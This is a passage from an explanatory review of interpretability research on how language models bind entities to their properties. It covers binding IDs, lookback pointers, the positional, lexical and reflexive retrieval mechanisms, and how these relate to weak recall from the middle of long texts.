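| Names | 0 | 1 | 98 | 100 |
| Both | 97 | 99 | 97 | 100 |

The score only compares the two places in the text, so a model that had lost the binding and was guessing would still be right half the time. LLaMA scored near zero because it gave the other person's answer almost every time, which is strong evidence that the bindings were switched rather than lost. Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original answers, which also rules out that the added vectors had simply damaged the stored information.

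Swapping the tags also changed the model's answers in a task that required further reasoning. In one example, the text said only that Elizabeth lives in the capital of France. The question added facts, such as that the person living in Paris likes tan, and asked which colour Elizabeth likes. LLaMA 65B answered 73 to 79 per cent of these questions correctly. Swapping either set of tags alone reduced this to between 24 and 28 per cent, and swapping both brought it back to between 71 and 77 per cent.

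### Distances between tags

Feng and Steinhardt also tested which other vectors could serve as tags in LLaMA 13B. They gave both pairs in a text the same tag, which reduced accuracy to chance, and then added a different vector to each pair. They made these vectors by combining tag differences from texts with three pairs. Many combinations worked, including some with negative coefficients, but random vectors did not.

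Accuracy depended on how far apart the two vectors were. It stayed near 50 per cent when they were close together, but the model could distinguish the pairs again when they were far apart. Feng and Steinhardt suggest that some attention heads may compare tags directly. If so, a model reading a story with many characters could mix up those whose tags are close together.

### Other tasks, names and models

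If the tags are abstract, a tag from a text about capitals should also work in a text about food. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt removed the tag differences from capital-city texts with three pairs and added differences they had measured on other tasks:

| Source of the tags | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Capital cities | 88 |
| Capital cities, with all the names before all the countries | 87 |
| People and the foods they like | 80 |
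| Coloured shapes | 71 |
| People and short biographies | 47 |
| Random vectors | 31 |
| No tags | 30 |

Guessing would score 33 per cent. The second row comes from sentences of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively". Here the names are not next to their countries, and both pairs are in the same sentence, so the tag can't simply mark which sentence a word belongs to. Scores were lowest for the biographies, which also differed in that each property was about a sentence long, with its information spread over many tokens.

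The tags don't depend on particular names either. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall", but with arbitrary tokens in place of real words. They estimated the two tags from half of the names and swapped them in questions about the other half. The network then gave the other entity's property every time. With a vocabulary of only five words, this happened 23 per cent of the time, perhaps because a network that sees so few combinations can learn each one individually without developing a general tag.

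Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, LLaMA and Pythia, and the tag swaps worked more reliably in larger models. One multiple-choice task was an exception. The model read a list such as "C: Negative, A: Positive" and then had to classify a film review by giving the right letter. The experimenters replaced the vectors at the end of each option with those from a list with the letters exchanged. "Negative" and "Positive" were in the same order in both lists, so the tags should have been the same and the answer should not have changed. The answer nearly always changed, which suggests that the vectors at the end of "Negative" contained the letter itself.

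That result came from one 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu, and may not hold for multiple-choice questions in general. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) cites a later argument that models may find the right option's position in the list and then convert that position into a letter.

### Is the tag just an order number?

Feng and Steinhardt averaged over all the first pairs and all the second pairs, so their tags could mean "first" and "second". Position independence doesn't rule this out, because the model could write "first" into a vector when it reads the word, and the label would still be there after an experimenter changed the word's apparent position.

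Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked directly for an order number. Their texts list seven objects in seven boxes, beginning with coffee in Box Z and a stone in Box M, and end with an unfinished sentence about one of the boxes. For each of 1,000 texts, they collected the vector at the box's letter in the unfinished sentence. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, one direction put the boxes in the order in which the text had introduced them.

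Moving the vector for Box Z along this direction changed the answer. In one text the objects were coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order:

| Steps along the direction | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What Box Z contains | coffee | stone | map | map | string | watch | meat |

The map is repeated and the coat is missing because each place in the order covers a range of values along the direction, so a step of fixed size can stay within one range or jump over the next. The same intervention worked on Llama 3, Qwen 1.5 and Pythia models, and with sentences about people who sell, move or bring things.

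The direction doesn't just encode the number of tokens before a box. Adding filler such as "I see that" at the start of a text moves every box to a later position without changing the order, and the filler's length hardly affected the values along the direction. In another test, Dai and colleagues inserted a long run of "ah, ah" after the first pair. One step along the direction still led to the second object, even though an "ah" now occupied that object's original position.

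But order alone can't be enough for binding. Dai and colleagues also wrote texts that mention the same objects and boxes without relating them, such as one where the speaker sees an apple and there is a Box E somewhere else. The order numbers of objects and boxes matched almost as closely as before. If matching numbers were enough, the model would place the apple in Box E. Something else must represent whether and how the two are related.

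*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether models count people or statements, using texts like "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person named, but she appears in the second statement. After a question about Carol, the vector at the last token was closer to the typical vector for a second statement than to the one for a third in 96 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

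Zhou also estimated a vector for the difference between asking about one statement and asking about another, and added it to the model's representation of a question about a new text with four statements. Qwen 2.5 7B then answered from the intended statement 84 per cent of the time, Gemma 3 4B 54 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 36 per cent. Random vectors almost never worked. When one statement had two subjects, vectors based on the order of statements worked 65 per cent of the time in Qwen, while those based on the order of names never did. Because these vectors come from the question and not from the stored names and properties, they show which numbering the model uses to find an answer, but they don't prove that every stored tag contains the same number.

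The low figure for Llama means the model could also be using information other than order. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) found such information in attention heads that locate the right box in a list of nine items, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Part of each key matched the item's place in the order, and another part matched the identity of the item in the question. Exchanging either part between two boxes moved some of the head's attention to the wrong box, and exchanging both moved most of it. This fits Gur-Arieh and colleagues' argument that models combine three ways of retrieving a property, only one of which relies on order.

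Order accounts for much of what Feng and Steinhardt called an abstract tag, but a model can also use the name. Their experiments couldn't fully separate the two kinds of information, because in a short list with one property per person, a model doesn't need to distinguish "the first pair" from "the first person".

In a story, counting statements and counting characters can give different results. If Mirel carries a lantern in the first sentence and puts on a hat in the fifth, she gets two numbers when statements are counted but only one when characters are. An informal forum post describes sparse-autoencoder features in a small model that support counting characters. In a story where Tim meets Sally, one feature is active at every later mention of Tim because he is the first character, and another at every later mention of Sally because she is the second. The post's writer also once found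 a feature for objects that belong to the second character, but had trouble finding it again. This evidence is only suggestive, because the post doesn't report testing whether the model uses these features. A possible compromise is to number entities and relations separately, as *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) proposes.

### From short lists to stories

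The evidence for binding IDs comes mostly from very short texts. Feng and Steinhardt used two or three pairs, and Dai and colleagues used seven. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues increased the number to twenty, the order signal blurred in the middle of the list. A novel can easily have more than twenty characters, and it doesn't introduce them in a list.

The sentences were also simple, usually with one name and one short property in a fixed pattern. Zhou's results suggest that this simplicity raised the success rate. When the statements appeared in short paragraphs with varied verbs and unrelated sentences between them, the rate fell from 84 to 45 per cent in Qwen, from 54 to 42 in Gemma and from 36 to 14 in Llama.

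Feng and Steinhardt chose single-token names, so their experiments don't show which token of a longer invented name would carry the tag, or whether an unfamiliar name would get a weaker tag. The models they tested are also several years old, though Zhou tested newer ones with up to 32 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't run these experiments on the leading closed models because the experiments require access to a model's internal vectors.

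## How does the model find the right property later?

Suppose the lantern passage ends before any trade, with the words "Tovan's lantern is". The word "red" is several positions back, and the model has to bring that information to the last token before it can write the colour. On the binding-ID account, the model retrieves the colour whose tag matches Tovan's. This account doesn't specify which components do the matching or what they pass to one another.

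### A circuit that passes on a position

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) gave an early answer, using the now outdated Llama 7B. Each prompt listed the contents of seven boxes, which never changed. A text might place the apple in Box F and the computer in Box Q, and end with "Box F contains the". The list named each object before its box, while the final sentence named the box first, so the model couldn't answer by finding the same string of words earlier and continuing it.

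The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the answer. For each text, they made a scrambled version with different objects, different boxes and a different question. They then replaced the signal that one head sends to one later component with the signal from the scrambled run, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. This identified the heads that affect the output most directly, then the heads that most affect those, and so on. After pruning, the circuit had 72 heads, a small part of the model's 1,024, even with a few counted more than once because they work at several places in the text.

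| Group | Members | Where they work | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Readers | 5 | the box's label in the list | collect information about that statement |
| Position Detectors | 20 | the box's label in the question | detect the position of the right object |
| Position Transmitters | 7 | the last token | bring that position to the end of the text |
| Value Fetchers | 40 | the last token | attend to the object at that position and copy it |

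So most of the chain carries a position, and the object itself moves only in the final step. Prakash and colleagues tested this with pairs of texts for which each hypothesis predicts a different word. In the first text, a document was in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and the question was about Box X. In the second, a book, a cup and a computer were in Boxes A, B and C, and the question was about Box C. If a head carries the position of the answer, copying its output from the second text into the first should make the model write "cross", the third object in the first text. Most of the Position Detectors and Transmitters behaved this way, while the Value Fetchers carried the object. The Structure Readers responded to none of the tests, so their name is based only on where they attend.

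Prakash and colleagues then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average. The circuit alone answered 66 per cent of questions correctly, the same as the whole model, while guessing would score 14 per cent. Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. When the researchers disabled all 40 Value Fetchers, the circuit never answered correctly, but the whole model still answered 19 per cent of questions correctly, so heads outside the circuit can partly compensate for their loss.

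The title of the study refers to *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on narrower data. Two of the fine-tuned versions of Llama 7B had practised only arithmetic, and yet they were much better at the boxes. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Model | Further training | Whole model | Llama's 72 members alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | none | 66 | 66 |
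| Vicuna 7B | conversations | 67 | 65 |
| Goat 7B | arithmetic, with small added matrices | 82 | 73 |
| FLoat 7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82 | 72 |

The same heads do the same jobs in all four models, but do them better in the models trained on arithmetic. To find out which job had improved, the researchers ran Goat and Llama on the same text and copied the outputs of Goat's heads into Llama. Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs alone raised Llama to Goat's level, and copying the Position Transmitters' outputs also helped a good deal. The success of this copying suggests that both models encode the position in the same form. Goat's circuit has 175 heads, including 54 of the 72 in Llama's. Training on arithmetic evidently improved and enlarged a circuit that already existed.

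### Pointer, address and payload

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) described a more general pattern, the *lookback*, in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. The Value Fetchers' last step looks like one case of it. In the cloakroom comparison used for binding IDs, the coat is the *payload*, the content the model will need later. The number on the coat is the *address*, which the model stores beside the payload. The number on the owner's ticket is the *pointer*, which the model places at the later token where it needs the payload. Both numbers are copies of one original, the *source reference*.

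An attention head retrieves the property. It computes its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses, and the value at the position where query and key match supplies the payload. The pointer and address can be different vectors, because the head multiplies them by different matrices first, and only the dot product of the results needs to be large. For example, if the scaled dot product were 5 at the right address and 1 at the only other one, the attention weights would be in the ratio e⁵ to e¹, and the right address would get 98 per cent of the attention.

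Training may produce such a scheme because the question is not yet in the model's context while it reads a story. Working out the answer to every possible question in advance would be wasteful. Instead, the model labels what has happened and leaves it in place, where it can serve many questions, and builds a pointer only when a question arrives.

### What Bob believes about the bottle

To test the idea, Prakash and colleagues wrote short stories in which two characters each fill a container. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The researchers told the model that characters have beliefs only about what they did themselves or could observe. The model should therefore answer "beer" when asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, and "unknown" when asked what he believes the cup contains. Most of the smaller models they tried did poorly. Llama 3 70B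 answered 95 per cent of such questions correctly, and most of the results below come from 80 pairs of stories that it got right.

The proposed algorithm uses two lookbacks in a row:

1. While reading, the model gives each item an order number. Bob is the first character, the bottle the first object and beer the first drink. Carla, the cup and coffee are all second.
2. The vector at "beer" collects "first character, first object" as an address. Its payload is "first drink".
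3. The question about Bob and the bottle sends "first character, first object" to the last token as a pointer. The pointer matches the address at "beer" and brings back "first drink".
4. "First drink" now serves as a pointer itself. It leads to "beer" a second time, and this time brings back the word.

An interchange intervention supports this two-step lookup, in which the model first retrieves only a drink's number in the order and later uses that number to retrieve the word. In the original story, the right answer was "coffee", the second drink. The other story reversed the order of the characters and objects and used new drinks, and its answer was "tea", the first drink. When the experimenters transplanted the vector at the last token from the other story into the original, at any layer from 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". That is the first drink in the original story and the right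 answer in neither, so the vector must have carried "first". After layer 56, the same transplant produced "tea" in all 80 cases, because the model had replaced the number with the word between layers 52 and 56.

Prakash and colleagues also tested whether the pointer and the address come from the same source. They swapped the order numbers at the characters and objects in the story. If the model copies those numbers to both the pointer and the address, the two should change together and the answer should stay the same, which it did. They then repeated the swap but held the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that the addresses kept their old numbers. When they did this at layers 20 to 34, the answer switched to the other drink.

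Some stories include a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so he knows what is in the cup. The researchers tried to change the model's answer from "unknown" to the right drink by transplanting vectors from a story with such a sentence. Replacing the vectors at the sentence itself worked at layers 10 to 23, while replacing those at the question worked only after layer 31. From layer 24 to 31, the change required both replacements, probably because each one alone altered only the pointer or only the address. This lookback may fetch the order number of the observed character, but that can't be determined from experiments with only two characters in each story.

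The mechanism here seems to be general rather than specific to beliefs. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) looked for a dedicated belief mechanism and found a general one that also responds when a photograph or a program's state differs from the world. Vectors estimated from photographs and programs shifted answers about beliefs 75 to 111 per cent as much as vectors from belief stories did. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that read images. Replacing the queries of 32 attention heads redirected the model to another part of the picture in 74 per cent of cases, while doing the same to 32 random heads never did.

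If models look up properties when needed, they shouldn't have to carry every property along as the text grows. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) supports this. It used texts that gave a colour to each of two entities, and tested whether a probe could read one entity's colour from the vectors at that entity. The probe could read the other entity's colour there almost as well, and the small advantage for the entity's own colour shrank to about zero within some 16 sentences of filler. The paper concludes that the model rereads the binding from its source, which fits the lookback. The model may therefore still be able to retrieve Mirel's lantern even if a probe finds no trace of it at a late mention of her name.

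Most of these experiments replace whole vectors, so the match between a pointer and an address has to be inferred from the model's answer. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) notes that its candidate pointer still needs to be tested on queries and keys. Lee and colleagues, who found order and identity in the keys of Llama 3.1 8B, use a method that analyzes queries and keys directly. It averages the products of query and key components over pairs in which one feature matches, and subtracts the average over pairs in which it doesn't. Other features cancel out, and the remainder shows which query and key directions have to align. In a small attention head with known features, moving the keys along the recovered directions shifted all the attention to the chosen token. The method works less well when a head represents more features than its vectors have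 room for, because the features then overlap.

### Jam, ale or pie

The lookback stories had only two characters, whose positions, "first" and "second", are hard to confuse, and the questions always asked for the last item in a statement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore extended the lists to as many as twenty groups and also asked about earlier items in a statement. They tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two tasks. They tested two of the models on ten tasks, with subjects that included chemistry experiments, sports events and Python dictionaries.

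Their running example uses two texts:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question | Normal answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Other text | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

As in the lantern version of this test, the experimenters replace the last token's vector in the original run with the one from the other text. They do this at the last layer before the model fetches the answer, so the vector should hold whatever the model uses to find it. There are three candidates:

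- **Positional.** The vector carries the place of the group in question. Ann is in the second group of the other text, and the second group of the original contains *jam*.
- **Lexical.** The vector carries the item that the question names. That is Ann, and in the original Ann loves *ale*.
- **Reflexive.** The vector carries a direct pointer to the answer. The answer in the other text is pie, and the pointer finds *pie* in the original.

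An answer of "pie" is ambiguous, though, because the vector might already have contained the word itself instead of a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues settled this by changing the other text so that Ann loves cod, which appears nowhere in the original. The model did not answer "cod" at the layer they had been testing, but it did one layer later. The model can therefore name a food that is missing from its text, so at the earlier layer the vector must have held only a pointer, which matched nothing in the original.

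### Why the model needs a pointer to the answer

The lexical mechanism works for the question "What does Tim love?" Because "tea" comes after "Tim", the vector at "tea" can hold Tim as its address and tea as its payload. When asked about Tim, the model can use that address to find the vector and retrieve "tea".

To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to retrieve "Tim". The vector at "Tim" can't have tea as its address, because attention runs only backwards and "tea" comes after "Tim". Instead, the model stores a pointer at "tea" that came from Tim's own vector and leads back there, which is why the mechanism is called reflexive. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model collects this pointer from the first "tea", moves it to the last token and uses it to fetch "Tim".

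The model needs the pointer only if it fetches the answer from the answer's own token, as the Value Fetchers do. The cod experiment indicates that this happens here too. One-way attention would also allow the model to store the name "Tim" at "tea" and read it off later, without a pointer.

Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model in the study, showed signs of the extra step. Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked attention from the item in the question to its earlier mention in the list. When the answer came before that item in its statement, blocking this attention at only layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6 per cent. When the answer came after the item, the model still got 90 per cent right with attention from the question's item to the whole list blocked at every layer. In that case, the question already contains everything the lexical mechanism needs. The model also used reflexive information earlier, at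 layers 6 to 12, than positional and lexical information, which it used at layers 12 to 19.

The questions "What colour is Mirel's lantern?" and "Who carries the blue lantern?" concern the same fact but rely on partly different mechanisms, so a model that answers one correctly may still fail on the other.

### The blurred middle of the list

With twenty groups, the positional mechanism almost entirely determined the answer when the transplanted vector pointed to the first or last group. For groups in the middle of the list, it accounted for about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour. Many of the remaining answers came from nearby groups. For instance, a vector that pointed to the tenth group might yield the item from the ninth or the eleventh.

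For groups in the middle, the model relied mainly on the lexical and reflexive mechanisms, whose signals each peaked at one group and were absent at its neighbours. It relied mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its statement, and mostly on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last. When the answer was between two other items, the model used both.

A list of twenty groups is also longer than a list of three, so length might have caused the blur. The researchers padded the shorter lists with irrelevant sentences until they were as long as the longest, and the results barely changed. The number of groups therefore mattered much more than the number of tokens. The probe results were consistent with this. Using the model's vectors, probes could easily tell the first and last groups apart, but the vectors for middle groups overlapped, and more so in longer lists.

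*How LMs Use Pointers to Bind and Retrieve Entities*, a set of slides on the same work by Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, reports that the models' accuracy still stayed above 98 per cent as the number of groups grew. In ordinary text all three mechanisms point to the same item, and they point to different items only after the transplant. When the experimenters made position point to the same item as one of the other two, the model consistently gave that item. When they removed the items that the lexical and reflexive pointers were meant to find, the model relied on position and often gave a neighbouring item. This suggests that in a crowded scene, a model that can't use the names would tend to give a character the property of someone introduced just before or after.

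### Adding the three signals

Gur-Arieh and colleagues condensed their results into a formula. Let n be the number of groups, and let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point. The score of the candidate answer in group i is

Yᵢ = w_pos · N(i | i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref · 1{i = i_R}

N is the bell curve centred on i_P, with a standard deviation σ that depends on the place in the list:

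σ = α(i_P/n)² + β(i_P/n) + γ

1{…} equals one if the condition in the braces holds and zero otherwise. The weights w_lex and w_ref can differ between groups, while w_pos is a single number. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

In the example after the transplant, i_P = 2, i_L = 1 and i_R = 3. Take w_pos = 5, w_lex = 2, w_ref = 1 and σ = 1. These values are illustrative and do not come from the study. The bell curve is 0.399 at its centre, 0.242 one group away and 0.054 two groups away, so the scores are:

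- ale: 5 × 0.242 + 2 = 3.21
- jam: 5 × 0.399 = 1.99
- pie: 5 × 0.242 + 1 = 2.21
- tea: 5 × 0.054 = 0.27

The next table converts them into percentages. It also shows a sharper position signal, and the unaltered text, where all three mechanisms point to the fourth group:

| Case | ale | jam | pie | tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant, blurred position (σ = 1) | 58 | 17 | 21 | 3 |
| Transplant, sharp position (σ = 0.5) | 18 | 75 | 6 | 1 |
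| No transplant, blurred position (σ = 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 96 |

Blurring the position alone changes the top candidate from jam to ale, without any change to the weights. The same blur does almost no harm in the unaltered text.

To fit the real weights, the researchers made 150 transplants for every combination of the three target groups in lists of twenty. That is 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 combinations, or 1.2 million transplants. They fitted the formula to 70 per cent of the combinations and kept the rest for validation and testing. The measure of success was Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they don't overlap. These are the averages for Gemma 2 2B on a task about musicians, their music and their instruments:

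| Version of the formula | Similarity to the model's output |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, but position picks exactly one group | 0.85 |
| Lexical and reflexive only | 0.67 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Position only, picking exactly one group | 0.44 |

The previously prevailing view, that the model retrieves by position alone, predicted its answers less well than giving every group equal probability. It could do worse because it predicts only one group, and in these tests the model often chose another. The experimenters designed the tests so that the three mechanisms almost always conflicted, so 0.44 doesn't measure how well position would predict answers to ordinary questions. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the full formula scored 0.92 to 0.95, while position alone scored about the same as equal probabilities.

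Word order again mattered when one term was dropped at a time. Without the lexical term, similarity stayed at 0.94 when the answer came first in its statement but fell to 0.75 when it came last. Without the reflexive term, similarity was 0.69 when the answer came first and 0.92 when it came last.

The formula adds the three signals independently, but in the experiments they also affected one another. When the lexical and positional signals pointed to nearby places, the lexical signal grew stronger and the positional signal grew weaker. A nearby reflexive signal suppressed the lexical signal. The formula's high score suggests that these interactions make little difference overall.

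### Other architectures mix the signals differently

Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw the same pattern in all nine models and suggested that the strategy might be universal. But all nine use RoPE, a position-dependent rotation of queries and keys, in every layer. In many newer models, some layers attend only to a window of nearby tokens, while others attend to the whole text and may use another kind of rotation or none.

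In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the transplants on 22 models from eight families, using 29 tasks and twenty groups per list, and counted how often the answer followed each mechanism. Position had the largest share of the three in every model that used standard RoPE throughout, while either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism had the largest share in every hybrid. Position's share ranged from 22 per cent in a small version of Gemma 4 to 65 per cent in Qwen 2.5 72B. All three mechanisms were present in every model, so the earlier account lists the right mechanisms, but its description of how they combine does not hold across all models.

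These models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison can't show that the rotation is responsible. To isolate its effect, Enouen and Galhotra tested three small 665-million-parameter models trained with the same settings. On a box task, position determined 18 per cent of the answers with standard RoPE and 19 per cent when half the layers could attend only to nearby tokens. When the layers that attend to the whole text also lost their rotation, the figure dropped to 10 per cent and the lexical share rose from 47 to 69 per cent. The windows alone therefore don't cause the shift. Further probes suggested that a model with rotation only in its local layers represents positions less clearly, which would leave it less information for building order numbers.

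The design without rotation in its whole-text layers was better than standard RoPE at finding several relevant items in a long text and at answering questions about the text, but worse at telling similar keys apart. Such a model might have more trouble with a novel in which Mirel has a sister called Mirelle, or in which two people carry blue lanterns.

### Does this explain weak recall from the middle of long texts?

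Language models often use information from the beginning and end of a long text better than information from the middle, an effect researchers call *lost in the middle*. The blurred middle of the list looks like a small-scale version of this effect, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that this blurring may be part of its cause.

They tested this by inserting more and more filler between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time. For the filler, they wrote 1,000 sentences that introduce nothing to keep track of, such as "this is a known fact". Little changed at first, even when the text had grown tenfold. With more filler, the lexical mechanism lost influence and the model relied slightly more on position, while the positional signal became less precise. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the very first group,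 but it remained stronger in the second half. A model in this state would depend more on its least precise signal as its most precise one fades.

That may explain poor recall, but the link remains a hypothesis. The test recorded which signal determined the answer after a transplant. It did not show that the model made more mistakes about the middle of the text on ordinary questions, or that the blur caused them. In lists without filler, accuracy was above 98 per cent despite the blur, so the blur alone can't be enough to cause poor recall. The published filler results come from Gemma 2 2B on the box task. They also don't exactly match the usual effect, because the weak stretch covered nearly the whole first half of the text, not just its middle.

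Some rival explanations don't involve binding at all. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives the effect from the architecture of an untrained transformer. If each layer roughly averages over all earlier positions, the first tokens enter every average and their influence accumulates from layer to layer. The last token keeps its influence because the residual stream carries its own vector forward. A token in the middle has neither advantage, and in a network with H layers its influence is on the order of 1/(H − 1)!, or about three in a million for ten layers. Chowdhury presents this as a starting point that training may overcome. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) derives a bias that often favours both ends from the combined effects of one-way attention, the residual stream and the encoding of position.

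Training may also be why models recall the middle of a text poorly. According to *Lost in the Middle* (2025), training on tasks that require recall over long stretches leads a model to favour the beginning, while training on tasks that mostly need recent material leads it to favour the end. A model trained on both showed the familiar weakness in the middle. On this view, the model has adapted to the demands of its training rather than lost the information.

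These accounts could all be partly right. An architecture that gives middle tokens little influence might well produce blurred order numbers for them. To help decide the matter, an experimenter could sharpen the order signal for items in the middle of a long text and check whether the model then recalls them better. Hybrid models offer another test, since they rely less on position. If a blurred position is the main cause, they should forget less of the middle than comparable models with standard RoPE, provided the items have clearly different names.

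## How are several entities and their relations kept apart?

The mechanisms described so far let a model fetch one property of one entity. Following a story also requires comparing characters, such as judging whether Mirel is taller than Tovan, and distinguishing a character's properties of the same sort, such as the town where Mirel was born and the town where she lives. To compare two characters, a model could fetch both properties at the time of the comparison, or it could keep information about both characters in the vector at a single token. Bogdan and Lindsey looked for such shared vectors, mainly in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers.

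### The current entity and the previous one

Bogdan and Lindsey prepared 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight characters for a story. Each character has one of 15 traits, such as calm, brave or organized, and four sentences hint at it. One character, for example, collects smooth stones from riverbeds and holds them during meetings. They saved the layer 45 vector at the full stop of every sentence. At each full stop, their probe predicted the traits of all the characters described up to that point, which makes 4 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 144 predictions per prompt.

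An ordinary probe uses the same direction to detect "calm" whether the calm character is the one being described or someone from earlier in the list. Bogdan and Lindsey's probe has four classifiers, which can each use a different direction for the same trait, and a router for each character. The router uses the vector to weight each classifier's scores when the probe predicts that character's trait. Training adjusted the classifiers and routers together to minimize errors, without anyone assigning the classifiers their roles.

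Two of the classifiers have clear roles. One reads the trait of the character the text is describing, and the other reads the trait of the character described just before. Bogdan and Lindsey call the two classifiers' sets of directions the *current-entity slot* and the *prior-entity slot*. The weights of the two are almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so "the current character is calm" and "the previous character is calm" point in different directions, and one vector can hold both separately.

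The probe identified 30 per cent of the traits correctly with one classifier, 47 per cent with two and 56 per cent with four, while guessing would score about 7 per cent. It was almost perfect on the current character and good on the previous one, but the average is low because it did much worse on those further back. The first character was an exception, and its traits remained readable far into the list. Zhou found a similar advantage when adding a vector to redirect a question, which worked best when the target was the first statement in the list.

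The same two slots appeared when the user and the assistant took turns describing characters. Neither speaker had a slot of its own, although characters the user described stayed readable slightly longer.

### What the model uses the previous-entity slot for

Bogdan and Lindsey then ran four experiments, with 200 prompts each, on lists of six characters who each have one trait. In one list, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny, and David is brave, in that order.

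In the first experiment, the question was who came after Alice. The researchers made a second list that swapped Alice and Carol, so that David came after Alice. They then copied the keys and values at Bob's and David's sentences from this list into the original run. Although those two sentences have the same words in both lists and only the text before them differs, the model's preference shifted from Bob towards David. Copying the keys had more effect than copying the values, as one would expect if an attention head finds Bob by searching for "the previous character is Alice".

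In the second experiment, Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model whether any neighbours in the list had opposite traits. None did, so they tried to make the model detect a conflict between Alice and Bob. At the word "cool", they added the direction for an uncool previous character and subtracted the direction for a tall one. This made "yes" more likely, and the reverse change made it less likely. The effect appeared only when they changed the input to the components that process one position at a time, not when they changed the keys and values. The model therefore seems to compare the traits when it reads Bob's, which it could do because the question came before the list.

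The other two experiments used simple factual questions. When the question was "Is anyone tall?", copying Alice's sentence from a list where she is tall into one where she is funny made the model report a tall character, but copying Bob's sentence had almost no effect. The second question was which character is tall, and for this one Bogdan and Lindsey swapped the traits of Alice and Carol. Copying those two characters' sentences changed the model's answer, while copying the sentences after them did not. The model used Alice's sentence for both questions, even though a probe could have answered them from Bob's.

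Usually this doesn't make the model's answers worse, since Alice's sentence is still in the context. In other cases, a model answers wrongly even though its vectors contain the right answer. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, lists that paired eight nouns with eight actions. Each list was followed by random tokens and then a question about one noun. When a model answered wrongly, a probe on the last token still found the right action about 32 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 per cent for a random guess. The probe's answer changed when the question named a different noun from the same list, so it was not just detecting which words were present.

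In this case, the unused information helped correct the models' answers. Ravulapalli and colleagues pushed the last token's vector away from the model's answer and towards the probe's, without using the correct answer. Accuracy rose in all eight models they tried, by 17 percentage points on average, although the push also made between 3 and 36 per cent of the originally correct answers wrong. It helped four smaller models much less in a separate replication, correcting at most 19 per cent of the errors.

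### Two bindings on one token

Some sentences give a model no separate place for each binding. Bogdan and Lindsey used sentence pairs such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Linguists call this construction right-node raising. In "Bill supported, and Hillary opposed, NAFTA", an example from *The Semantics of Resource Sharing in Lexical-Functional Grammar*, "NAFTA" is the object of both verbs.

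Such sentences are easy for people to understand but awkward for a transformer, which can connect Alice with food only at the word "food" or later. It must also connect Bob with food there, through a different verb.

The test had 100 variations of these sentences, with four questions each. The model had to complete a sentence such as "Bob is the one who prepares" with its next token, so it could not reason in writing first. One control gave each fact its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."). The other kept two people and one object in a sentence but put the object first ("Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob"), so the model can store one binding at "Alice" and the other at "Bob".

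Guessing between food and drinks would score 50 per cent, but even 75 per cent isn't good evidence of success. A model that stores only one of the two bindings at each object would score 75 per cent by answering half of the questions correctly and guessing on the other half (50 + 25).

Qwen3-32B barely beat chance on the shared-object sentences. Much larger open models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B, often made mistakes too. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, and they did much better when the object came first, so the difficulty comes from word order, not the number of facts. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest closed models in the test, succeeded most consistently.

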